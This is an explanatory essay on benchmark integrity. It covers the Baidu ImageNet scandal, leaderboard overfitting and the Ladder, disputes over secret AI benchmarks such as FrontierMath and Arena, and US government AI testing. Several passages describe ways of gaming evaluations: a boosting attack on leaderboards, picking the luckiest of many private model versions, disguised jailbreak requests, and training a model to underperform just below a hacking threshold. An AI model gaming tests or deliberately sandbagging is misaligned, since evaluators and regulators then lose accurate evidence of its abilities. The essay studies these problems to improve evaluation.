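In early 2015 several companies were competing for the lowest error rate on the ImageNet test set. Microsoft reported 4.94% and Google 4.82%. Then a team at Baidu, a Chinese internet company, reported 4.58%, which was 0.24 percentage points lower than Google's result. In *Deep Image*, Wu, Yan and colleagues (2015) called this the best result to date and credited a custom-built supercomputer, larger networks and heavily altered copies of the training images.

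On 19 May ImageNet announced that one group had got around the weekly limit by creating several accounts. Two weeks later the organisers reported that the Baidu team had used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015, including more than 40 in five days in March. The limit of two a week would have allowed about 48 over that period.

ImageNet's organisers told the team that its results were not directly comparable with other teams' results, and asked it not to use the server or enter the challenge for 12 months. Ren Wu, who led the team, apologised for what he called a mistake. Baidu dismissed him after an inquiry. He told AIwire (2015) that the team had broken no rules and that the allegation of cheating was "completely baseless".

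The organisers noticed the irregularities only after five and a half months. They could also do very little to punish anyone beyond excluding them and telling other researchers. If they had required each institution to sign an agreement before submitting, as NIST does for face recognition, opening 30 accounts would have been much harder.

### How much luck can add

A team that submits many equally good versions of a program can report whichever scores best by chance. Let s be the standard error of one score and k the number of submissions. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the chance that one score beats its true value by more than t standard errors is at most exp(−t²/2). Among k submissions, the expected number that do so is at most k × exp(−t²/2), which falls to one when t = √(2 ln k). The best of k equally good submissions therefore gains, on average, at most about

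s√(2 ln k).

Suppose the Baidu program was really no better than Google's, with a true error of 4.82%. On 100,000 images,

s = √(0.0482 × 0.9518 / 100,000) ≈ 0.00068,

or 0.068 points. For 200 submissions, √(2 ln 200) is about 3.26, so luck could add up to 0.22 points. This is almost the whole margin of 0.24.

The real gain from this kind of luck was probably much smaller, because the formula is most accurate when the submissions' errors are independent. Versions of one program mostly fail on the same photographs, so most of their luck is shared and has no effect on which one scores best. If any two versions differed in correctness on only 1% of the images, the unshared part of s would be about 0.022 points, and the best of 200 would gain about 0.07 points.

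By the same formula, the team could have gained up to 0.19 points with the 48 submissions it was allowed, only 0.03 less than with 200. The gain grows so slowly with k that only a very strict limit would reduce it much. With three submissions, the number NIST allows in a year for each main face recognition test, the maximum gain would be 0.10 points. Using four times as many test images would also help, because it would halve s.

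The organisers said that besides choosing the best of many versions, a team can use each score to decide what to try next. These gains can add up. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, demonstrate this with an attack on a test of yes-or-no questions. The attacker submits many sets of random answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and answers each question by a majority vote among them. Each kept set is right slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages.

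On a test of 4,000 questions, 200 random submissions would give the attacker a final score of about 55%, compared with about 52% for the best single submission. The attacker still knows nothing about the subject and would score 50% on new questions. The false gain grows roughly with √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of questions, so quadrupling the submissions doubles the gain. Nothing in the organisers' account suggests that Baidu did this, and the attack would be harder with 1,000 categories. Still, the 0.22 points above is not an upper limit on what 200 submissions could achieve.

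Labeling errors were another reason not to take a margin of 0.24 points very seriously. Russakovsky and colleagues checked 1,500 test images and found about five with the wrong label, or 0.3%.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt published their remedy in February 2015, while the Baidu team was still submitting. Their leaderboard, the Ladder, shows a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by more than a set amount. Otherwise it repeats the previous best.

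Suppose the step is 0.1 percentage points and a team's best error so far is 5.0%. The team submits a version with an error of 4.95%, and the leaderboard still shows 5.0%. It then submits one with an error of 4.87%. This improvement is larger than the step, so the leaderboard shows 4.9%, because the Ladder also rounds to the nearest step. The team cannot tell whether the first change helped slightly or did harm, so it cannot exploit small chance patterns in the test set.

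Blum and Hardt prove that, with a suitable step, the leaderboard's error after k submissions on a test set of n examples is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), however cleverly the team chooses its submissions. This bound depends on k only through its logarithm, while the error on an ordinary leaderboard can grow with √k. They also give a version that sets the step automatically by testing whether an improvement is larger than chance would typically produce. They tried it on 1,785 submissions to a photo-rating contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning competitions. The top ten changed only slightly, and the differences were not statistically significant.

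The simplest version keeps a separate record for each team, so it assumes that each team has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so with 30 accounts the organisers would have needed roughly 30 times as many images. Blum and Hardt also describe a stricter version that compares each submission with the scores already on the leaderboard from any account, so it does not depend on honest registration.

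The Ladder reports a developer's best result so far. This works for a contest, but in a safety evaluation, a developer whose new model is less safe than its last one would keep the old score. An AI safety evaluator using the Ladder would have to start a new record for each released model and report clear deterioration as well as clear improvement.

### Did repeated use spoil the test?

By 2019 researchers had tuned programs to ImageNet for almost a decade. If the programs had mainly learned the quirks of its images, they should have done much worse on new ones, and the most recent programs should have lost the most accuracy.

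Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* by building a new set of 10,000 images. They took the photographs from Flickr, the original source, chose ones uploaded in a similar period, and had Mechanical Turk workers check them under the original instructions. They then tested programs from the previous decade, including the 2012 winner, on both the old and the new images, this time allowing only one guess per image.

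Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points. The best program dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. But the order of the programs hardly changed, and the better ones lost slightly less. A straight line fits the results well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points.

Each point of improvement on the old images came with a gain of roughly 1.1 points on the new ones. If researchers had increasingly tuned their programs to the old images, the gain on the new ones would have been less than one point.

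Recht and colleagues think the new images were simply harder. They had recorded the share of workers who agreed that each image belonged in its category. When they used the images with the highest agreement, accuracy was about 2 points higher than on the original set. When they matched the original set's level of agreement as closely as they could, it was about 12 points lower. The labels were correct in both cases. This is bad news for anyone renewing a test, because a seemingly minor choice of images moved the scores by 14 points, about as much as the gap between the best and worst neural networks developed after 2012.

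The study recreated ImageNet's public validation set, not the hidden test set behind the server. Most researchers had tuned their programs on the validation set, which they could use without limit, so it was a good place to look for inflated scores. However, Recht and colleagues could not rule out that tuning had inflated every program's score by about the same amount.

Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), avoided the problem of harder images by studying 120 Kaggle competitions. Kaggle divides each test set into two parts, usually at random. Contestants see their scores on one part during the competition, and their scores on the other decide the winner. If they tune their models to the first part, they should score lower on the second.

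In most of the 34 competitions scored by accuracy, the average gap between the two parts was within two points and about as likely to favour one part as the other. Five had larger gaps, but their test sets were very small or not divided at random. One used only 90 examples for its public ranking. In a competition with more than 24,000 submissions, the top tenth did about one point worse on the second part. Roelofs and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 examples as a reasonable minimum, far more than many AI safety tests have.

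Hardt, who had co-invented the Ladder, also worked on this study, which questions whether limits on reusing a test set do much good. The two papers are compatible because the Ladder protects against the worst a contestant could do, while the Kaggle study measured the behavior of ordinary contestants, who had little reason to tune to a ranking that would not decide the prize. An error of one point hardly affects the conclusion that image recognition improved enormously, but it is four times Baidu's margin over Google and could decide whether a model passes a safety threshold.

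### What training on the web changed

These reassuring results date from a time when developers controlled their training data much more closely. Until 2014 ImageNet contestants could use only the images the organisers supplied. The organisers then added a separate category for outside data, partly because researchers could no longer agree on what counted as "outside". While the training set was fixed and the test labels secret, information about the answers could reach a program only through its scores.

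Models are now trained on web-scale data, so contamination can raise a model's score on a test even if its developer has never submitted to it. Limiting submissions does not prevent this. The effect can also be much larger, at seven points in the example in section 1 compared with about one point among the top Kaggle entries.

Recht and colleagues suggested that repeated use may have done so little harm because researchers all trained similar networks on the same images. This limited the range of programs they could produce, and few of these would fit the test set by accident. A developer that chooses its own data has far more freedom. It can write or generate thousands of practice questions in the style of a benchmark without copying any of them. Developers also still select the luckiest of many versions, which has caused problems in chatbot rankings.

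The two studies' methods can still expose such tuning, as can the mix of fixed and new questions in NIST's video search evaluation. But the comparison works only once if the new items become public. Recht and colleagues released their images online, so repeating the experiment today would require another set.

### Why it closed

*Introduction to Computer Vision* says the classification contest ended because it was saturated and had largely served its purpose by 2017. Two years earlier, programs had achieved error rates below 5.1%, the usual estimate for humans. Microsoft's researchers, in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015), described their 4.94% as the first published result to do so, but added that this did not make machines better than people at recognising objects in general. The human estimate came from one person, who practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500. A second person,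 who practised on only 100, got 12% wrong. The 5.1% estimate has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points, so Microsoft's result was not clearly better.

With 100,000 images, the test could still separate close competitors in 2017, because the standard error at an error rate of 2.25% is only about 0.05 percentage points. The organisers could also have made the test harder just by allowing one guess instead of five. In Recht and colleagues' study, even the best program got 17% of the original images wrong with one guess. Some of those errors would have been unfair to count, because many photographs show several objects. But the differences between competitors had stopped being interesting while the test could still detect them.

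Saturation explains why the organisers retired one task, but not why the whole challenge stopped. In 2014 Russakovsky and colleagues wrote that detection, which requires a program to find every object from 200 categories, was far from solved. That year's winner scored 43.9% out of a possible 100%. The researchers named an even harder task as the next step, in which a program would mark exactly which pixels belong to each object.

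Harder tasks needed much more labelling. Russakovsky and colleagues estimated that checking 60,000 images for all 200 categories one by one would take 80 times as much work as giving 150,000 images a single label each. They avoided most of this work by asking general questions first, so that a worker who saw no animal in an image was not asked about cats, but writing the questions took surprisingly long. Someone had to raise the money and do this work for each new task. CASP had paid staff when its main task became too easy, and TREC has a committee that replaces old tracks every year. The ImageNet organisers had other jobs and would probably have gained more from new research than from running a ninth round.

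The organizers also had less reason to continue because others had taken up the harder problems. COCO, a newer image dataset, already included the outlines of objects, and the two projects held a joint workshop in 2015. Computer vision therefore lost little when the challenge ended. Ending an evaluation of dangerous capabilities would do more harm, because governments and companies most need a harder test when every leading model passes the existing one.

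## Privately run secret benchmarks for advanced AI

Private organisations now run many of the best-known tests of advanced AI, and they often keep the test items secret. They can start a test faster than a standards agency can, but they have to raise the money themselves, and the companies that could give the most are usually the ones whose models they test.

FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. ARC Prize, a non-profit foundation, runs ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles and games that people can solve without specialist knowledge. AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, measures how often chatbots respond unsafely to hazardous requests. Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a company that runs a website where the public votes on which of two anonymous chatbots gave the better answer.

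| Benchmark | Who pays | Who owns the hidden items | Who gets access |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | OpenAI, for the core problems | OpenAI, for the problems it commissioned | OpenAI has most problems and solutions; Epoch can test any company's models |
| ARC-AGI | The founders, individual donors and five AI labs | ARC Prize | Companies receive some tasks during testing and must agree not to keep them; other tasks stay offline |
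| AILuminate | MLCommons and its members, including AI companies | MLCommons | MLCommons runs the hidden prompts; developers practise on separate ones |
| Arena | Investors and customers, including AI developers | No fixed items; Arena holds the users' prompts and votes | Anyone can vote; developers can test unreleased models and get some of the data |

### The FrontierMath dispute

OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 FrontierMath problems, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. It could see the problems and their solutions, except for a set that Epoch planned to withhold. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It also needed permission to publicly disclose OpenAI's involvement.

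More than 60 mathematicians helped write the problems. Epoch had them sign confidentiality agreements and told them not to email about the problems or use online editors. Many didn't know that an AI company was paying for the work, or that it would receive their solutions.

Epoch asked OpenAI for permission to disclose the partnership before it announced FrontierMath in November 2024, but received it only around the time OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December. OpenAI reported that o3 had solved 25.2% of the problems, compared with a previous best of 2.0%, according to The Decoder. Epoch then added a sentence to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support, but did not mention that OpenAI had the problems.

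In January 2025 an Epoch contractor posted a complaint titled *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* on the web forum LessWrong. Fortune (2025) reported that Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologized and said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems.

Besiroglu's reply left two points unclear. He wrote that a holdout set unseen by OpenAI allowed Epoch to check results independently, but Epoch's lead mathematician said the team was still developing the set and had not yet verified the o3 score. Besiroglu also wrote that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing who funded the work. Epoch later said the contract had not stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, which was what many of the mathematicians most wanted to know. Both statements could be true if the contract only forbade naming OpenAI.

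A promise not to train on the problems would not have stopped OpenAI from testing many experimental models on them and keeping whatever changes raised the score, as commenters on the post pointed out. Teams could tune their programs to ImageNet in much the same way. An OpenAI researcher said the company had not used FrontierMath to guide the development of o3, but outsiders had no way to check. When Epoch later tested the public version of o3, it scored about 10%. The earlier result probably came from a different version with more computing power, so the difference does not show that OpenAI cheated.

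Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they started work, and to publish both. It also completed the holdout set. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that this left OpenAI with all 290 problems in the three easier tiers but solutions to only 237 of them. In Tier 4, the hardest, OpenAI had 28 of the 48 problems, with their solutions.

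On the easier tiers, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. On Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 55% of the others. Epoch found neither difference statistically significant. OpenAI lacked the solutions to 53 problems in the easier tiers. With so few, the standard error of the gap there is about 7.5 points, so a leak would have to raise the score by roughly 15 points to be statistically significant. OpenAI also had the text of those 53 problems and could have paid mathematicians to solve them.

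### Errors in the secret problems

Secrecy also kept outsiders from finding mistakes. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and assumed 10% to be cautious. In May 2026, it announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third. Epoch ultimately corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, a total of 42%, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

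The errors had made models look weaker than they were. By the earlier analysis, models had collectively solved 57% of the problems, and Epoch was estimating how many of the rest were too hard for them. Since only about 58% of the problems were free of errors, many of the unsolved problems may have contained errors. The benchmark was probably much closer to saturation than Epoch knew or outsiders could have known.

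The rankings stayed similar after the correction, but all the scores rose. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 87% on the easier tiers and 88% on Tier 4. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 97.6% on Tier 4, which corresponds to 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch still kept private. With only one of those problems unsolved, Tier 4 can measure almost no further progress.

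Epoch AI's next benchmark, *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, has no answers to leak because it introduced 14 problems that professional mathematicians had tried and failed to solve. A computer program called a verifier can check a proposed solution even though nobody yet knows one. This resembles CASP's blind prediction, except that the answer may never be found. Epoch removes a problem once somebody solves it, so the benchmark shows what kinds of problem AI can solve but gives no score for comparing models.

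The funding is different too. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic organisation, gave a grant. Epoch AI charges for access to the verifiers to help pay for new problems, and has committed to offering that access on uniform terms and never exclusively. AI companies may still pay much of the cost, but none can buy an advantage over the others. Epoch AI explains that a later set of 68 problems uses Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Safety evaluators would find this approach hard to copy because no program can check whether a model is honest the way it can check a proof.

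### ARC Prize and degrees of secrecy

ARC-AGI tasks rely only on basic knowledge that children usually acquire before age four, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The first two generations use puzzles. The third, ARC-AGI-3, uses games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal.

ARC Prize divides its tasks into three groups. Anyone can download the public tasks. ARC Prize tests commercial models by sending the semi-private tasks to the companies' servers, so it requires each company to agree not to keep any data. The fully private tasks never leave ARC Prize's control, because contestants in its prize competition submit programs that run without internet access.

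The strongest models cannot take ARC Prize's most secure test because their developers offer them only over the internet. In December 2025, the best competition entry scored 24% on that test's private ARC-AGI-2 tasks, while the best verified commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6% on a less secure test. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) describes this as a mutual privacy problem, in which the developer wants to protect its model and the evaluator wants to protect its test.

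The foundation also takes money from AI companies. Its founders and individual donors funded it at first, and in November 2025 it announced that five frontier AI labs would help pay for ARC-AGI-3. It says donations do not affect testing, and it recruited academics to audit the process. The donors have an interest in the results, as DeepMind did when it gave money to CASP. But ARC Prize announced its sponsors before the benchmark came out, whereas OpenAI's role in FrontierMath became public after its release.

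The tasks did not stay difficult, even though they were secret. When ARC-AGI-3 launched on 25 March 2026, every frontier system that ARC Prize tested scored below 1% (Buntz, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*, 2026). Just over five months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. OpenAI reported 95.0% for the same model on ARC-AGI-2 and 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, so scores on all three generations of the benchmark are now close to the maximum.

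The 99.9% score depends on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored at most 62.7% on the semi-private games with the standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. It scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own methods for preserving the model's hidden reasoning between requests.

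The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* goes too far in treating the lower score as a rebuttal of OpenAI's claims, because people who use the model also benefit from its memory. The lower score is fairer for comparing companies under identical conditions, but the higher one is better evidence of what Astra can do. A safety evaluator looking for dangerous capabilities should care more about the higher score, since a criminal would use whichever harness worked best. Readers can debate this only because ARC Prize published its testing methods and both results while keeping the games secret.

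### AILuminate, a safety test run by an industry consortium

AILuminate is the only one of the four designed mainly to test safety. MLCommons released version 1.0 in December 2024, with 12,000 hidden prompts and a separate practice set. The prompts cover twelve kinds of hazard, including violent crime, self-harm and weapons of mass destruction. Specialised AI models judge whether each response is unsafe.

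MLCommons gives each chatbot one of five grades, from Poor to Excellent. Most of the grades depend on how the chatbot's rate of unsafe responses compares with that of a reference system, but Excellent requires a rate below 0.1%. No chatbot in the first results earned Excellent, though several, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, earned Very Good.

A rate of 0.1% means 12 unsafe responses to 12,000 prompts. If the automatic judges wrongly flagged one safe response in a thousand, even a perfect chatbot would have about 12 failures and might miss the top grade. If they missed half of the unsafe responses, a chatbot with a true rate of 0.15% could earn that grade. For chatbots near the top grade, the result may therefore depend as much on the judges' errors as on the chatbot. Outsiders cannot examine the disputed cases unless MLCommons reveals the prompts.

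Hiding the prompts makes it harder for a developer to train a chatbot to refuse those exact requests. The practice set helps honest developers find weaknesses, but it also shows them the style of the official test. A chatbot can learn to refuse blunt requests in that style and still give dangerous help when somebody disguises the request. MLCommons has since started testing resistance to such disguises, known as jailbreaks.

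Staff from AI companies helped develop the test, and the companies belong to MLCommons, the consortium that runs it. This gave MLCommons expertise and made companies more willing to take part. But members might agree more easily to test for hazards that every company already tries to prevent than for ones that would embarrass them.

### Arena and Llama 4

Arena gets new test items free because its users write the prompts. It turns their votes into chess-style ratings. If one model's rating is 100 points higher than another's, users should prefer it about 64% of the time.

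In April 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 models and advertised a rating of 1417 for one, Maverick, which put it second on Arena's leaderboard. The rating belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation that Meta had not released. Meta mentioned this, but many readers missed it. Arena said Meta's interpretation of Arena's policy did not match what it expected from developers, published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons, and changed its rules. When Arena tested the version people could download, it ranked 32nd.

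Later that month Singh and colleagues published *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a study of Arena's data and policies. They found that a few companies could privately test many versions of a model and publish only the results they liked. Meta had tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4.

The formula for ImageNet submissions gives a rough estimate of how much luck could add to a rating. With 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a rating has a standard error of about 6 points. The best of 27 equally good versions would gain at most about 16 points on average, and the best of three at most about 9. Sixteen points could change the order at the top, but Maverick fell thirty places, which is too far for luck to explain, so the experimental version must have been much better at pleasing voters than the released one.

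Singh and colleagues also found large differences in access to Arena data. They estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of it and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. In an experiment, training on Arena data improved a model's results on a related test by up to a relative 112%. Users' new prompts resemble earlier ones closely enough that training on the earlier ones helps.

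Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which develops models that Arena ranks, so they had an interest in the outcome too. Arena disputed parts of the study and replied that it publishes a rating only for the version a company releases. That rule stops a company from advertising the luckiest score of a version nobody can use, but the company can still use private tests to decide which version to release. Singh and colleagues recommended a public limit on the number of private versions and a ban on withdrawing scores.

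Arena began as a university project and became a company in 2025. It now has investors and sells evaluations to AI developers. This makes it more likely to survive, but it also means that Arena ranks its own customers.

Arena's ratings have no maximum, so they cannot saturate the way a mathematics test does, but they can stop being useful if voters cannot tell the best models apart. A ten-point lead means that voters prefer the higher-rated model only 51.4% of the time, and it takes about 4,600 direct comparisons to distinguish that from an even split. More votes would make such small differences detectable, but voters may still prefer a friendly wrong answer to a correct one, or fail to notice an unsafe one.

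### Secret items and open procedures

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, argues for hidden test sets housed outside the frontier labs under strict access controls. It cites evidence of contamination in widely used benchmarks. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) objects that private benchmarks give too much power to whoever runs them. That organisation alone decides who can take the test, which items to change and how to score the answers. The test also depends on the organisation's goodwill and continued funding.

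Esposito and Zhang try to keep the benefits of both by separating openness about items from openness about procedures. In their model, a benchmark's validity, meaning how well it distinguishes the best systems, changes from one period to the next:

next validity = (1 − δ) × current validity + A.

In each period, a benchmark loses a share δ of its validity. This share rises as the best models improve and as the items become more exposed, including through publication. Renewal adds validity A, which rises with investment, access to expert question writers, and accountability. Accountability depends on the organisation's independence from the companies it tests and on its openness about procedures, such as how it chooses experts, checks for leaks and retires items.

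Suppose renewal adds 20 units of validity a year. If the benchmark loses 40% of its validity each year, its validity settles at 20 / 0.4, or 50 units. If secrecy reduces the loss to 25%, it settles at 80. But without renewal, a benchmark that loses 25% a year has less than a third of its validity left after four years.

The model's conclusion that evaluators should hide items and reveal procedures follows almost directly from its assumptions. Esposito and Zhang assume that publishing items increases exposure and that open procedures improve renewal. They leave out the possibility that outsiders could improve a test by reading its items, which is what FrontierMath needed. Openness about procedures can also have a downside, since a detailed description of how experts write the items helps developers write similar ones for practice. The distinction between items and procedures is still useful,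 because Epoch could have disclosed OpenAI's access without revealing any problems.

Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, used a simulation to study what happens when an evaluator makes its tests private. The simulation included six AI developers, an evaluator, a regulator, a media organisation, four types of funder and 51 groups of users. In the main runs, language models made decisions for the developers, regulator and funders, and fixed rules governed the rest. Each run lasted 40 rounds, each representing about a month. The developers invested in six abilities, such as reasoning, coding and safety, and gradually learned which abilities each benchmark rewarded.

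The researchers compared benchmark scores with the satisfaction of users who needed similar abilities. When they moved from fully public to fully private benchmarks, the gap between score and satisfaction narrowed on 10 of the 13 benchmarks. It widened on the other three, which tested legal reasoning, clinical reasoning and following instructions. In runs where simple rules replaced the language models, the gap narrowed on nine.

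The gap widened because the private items tested a slightly different mix of abilities from the public ones. Suppose a model scores 0.5 on knowledge and 0.8 on reasoning. It would score 0.59 on a public clinical test that is 70% knowledge and 30% reasoning. It would score 0.62 on a private version split 60/40, although it is no more useful to a doctor. If user satisfaction is 0.55, the gap between score and satisfaction grows from 0.04 to 0.07.

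This result is weaker evidence about secrecy than it seems. Dave and colleagues represented privacy mainly as that change in the mix of abilities. This single change stood in for memorised items, practice on similar tasks and deliberately different private questions. When they kept the mix the same and hid only the items, no benchmark moved consistently in either direction. They also chose the abilities and the formula for user satisfaction, and the starting set of benchmarks affected which gaps widened. They offer the simulation as a source of hypotheses and do not claim that it predicts real markets. Its most plausible lesson for an evaluator is to publish the intended mix of abilities and check that the hidden items match it.

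### Making secrecy checkable

Outsiders who cannot see the test items need some way to check that an evaluator follows its published rules. Wohnig and colleagues propose that evaluators commit to their questions and answers in advance by publishing a cryptographic hash of each one. A hash is a short string of characters that a standard program calculates from a file. Changing one comma in the file gives a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same hash, or to recover a long, unpredictable file from its hash.

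The evaluator publishes the hashes before it tests any models. Later it reveals some of the items, and anyone can run the same program on them. If the hashes match, the evaluator has not changed those items since publishing the hashes. It could not, for example, have replaced questions that a sponsor's model got wrong. Someone could easily find a short answer such as "42" by hashing every likely answer, so the evaluator should add a long random string to each file before hashing it and reveal the string with the item.

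Wohnig and colleagues want evaluators to reveal a random subset of items so that other experts can check their quality and whether they have appeared elsewhere. The evaluator should not control the selection, because it could then reveal only its best items. It could use a public lottery draw to choose them, provided that it publishes the hashes and the selection rule before the draw.

Even a small sample can reveal that a benchmark has many errors. If 42% of its problems are flawed, the chance that a random sample of 12 includes at least one of them is 1 − 0.58¹², or more than 99%. The chance falls to about 22% if only 2% are flawed. Reviewers still have to notice the error, which could take an expert days on the hardest FrontierMath problems. The revealed problems are also no longer secret, so the evaluator has to pay for replacements. For a test about biological weapons, the evaluator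 could show the sample only to vetted experts, who could then confirm publicly that the hashes match.

A matching hash does not prove that the evaluator ran the test properly or marked the answers fairly. Wohnig and colleagues therefore also propose that evaluators run every model in the same sealed environment and keep signed records of each model's inputs and outputs. A hash also cannot show who else has a copy of the items. If Epoch had published hashes of its FrontierMath problems in November 2024, they could all have matched even while OpenAI held the solutions. The mathematicians could only have learned of OpenAI's access from Epoch, OpenAI or the contract.

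## Government AI institutes: public money without settled independence

A government can fund AI safety tests from taxes, so its evaluators do not have to ask the companies they test for money. These evaluators can also work with classified information about weapons, which no private benchmark could include. The United States, Britain and the European Union have all set up government bodies to do this work since 2023. But a government that wants its AI companies to do well, or wants to keep their models' abilities secret, may influence a test or suppress the results.

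### Three names for one American centre

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it inside NIST without an act of Congress, so no law set out what the institute had to test or publish. Leading developers voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. In late 2024 the institute and its British counterpart jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and published the results.

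In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, describes this as a shift in emphasis from safety towards standards and innovation. The centre kept testing models. The Federation of American Scientists' memo *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, which proposes a much larger centre, says CAISI's evaluations were rigorous and had earned the trust of both industry and government.

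On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The order probably explains the centre's third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

The American centre's budget has changed little despite its new name. The memo puts it at $10 million a year in mid-2025, and Congress provided up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). If a specialist costs $300,000 a year with overheads, $10 million pays for 33 people and leaves almost nothing for computers. CASP ran on less than a tenth of that budget, but it covers only one subject, while the American centre's work ranges from hacking to biological weapons.

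The centre has also struggled to keep a director. In April 2026 the government hired one and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. Since then the head of NIST has also served as acting director, and ABC News reports that other staff have left.

### A secret standard for hacking ability

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that gave national security agencies their own system for assessing advanced models. Under the procedure described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the agencies build a classified benchmark of hacking ability and set a classified threshold. A model that reaches the threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks the developer for access for up to 30 days before the model goes to "trusted partners", which include companies running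 critical infrastructure.

*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House completed the framework by its August deadline. The framework covers only hacking, so it could miss a model that gave excellent advice on biological weapons.

Companies take part voluntarily, but they have reason to worry about refusing. In June the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security, and the company disabled both models for all customers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). The models returned on 1 July. Any developer thinking of declining a test now knows that the government can take a model off the market by other means. This pressure may give the agencies better access than a request alone would, but it lacks the published rules and rights of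 appeal that a licensing law could provide.

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists objects that nobody outside can catch the agency's mistakes. This is a serious concern, because many errors went unnoticed in the secret FrontierMath problems. The federation proposes that the Department of Defense appoint outside assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. These centres have secure buildings and qualified staff, and they do not take developers' money.

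The proposal would make the assessors independent of AI companies but not of the government. The NSA is part of the Department of Defense, which would choose the assessors and already funds much of their work. The assessors could probably still find and report technical errors, since an engineer has little reason to hide a broken test item. It would be harder for them to object if they thought the NSA had set the threshold too high for political reasons.

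Outsiders have not been able to read the framework's key documents either. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for them under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. The White House's cyber office then declined to produce them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

### The end of public reports

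In early June the administration told the centre to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models, according to several people familiar with the matter cited by The Wall Street Journal (reported in Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. The centre was still publishing no research in November.

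Two former government officials told the Associated Press that by then the White House had also asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that the administration could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, but said that Trump had set up a Super Intelligence Force and asked his science advisers for a report on risks.

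The two officials spoke anonymously, and an informal reporting line does not prove that anyone has changed a finding. The Commerce Department has always answered to the president, so the centre was never legally independent of the White House. But an informal line makes interference harder to trace, because a phone call between two offices may leave no record, whereas an inspector or a court may later find a minister's written order.

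### When secrecy is justified

Evaluators have good security reasons to withhold some results. Criminals can learn from a detailed report on hacking which model to use and which methods work. If the report names a program that the model broke into, they can attack that program before its maker fixes it. Even a list of the steps where a model helped most with biological weapons could help somebody planning an attack.

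A public threshold also gives developers a reason to aim just below it. Suppose a model becomes "covered" when it completes 60% of the hacking tasks. A developer that wants to avoid a month's delay could train its model to refuse a few kinds of task so that it scores 59%. A criminal might then get past the refusals just by rephrasing the request. This is a reason to keep the threshold secret, though developers could still estimate it from which models the government selects.

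Confidentiality can also improve access. When participation is voluntary, a company may show an evaluator more of an unreleased model if it trusts the evaluator not to publish trade secrets.

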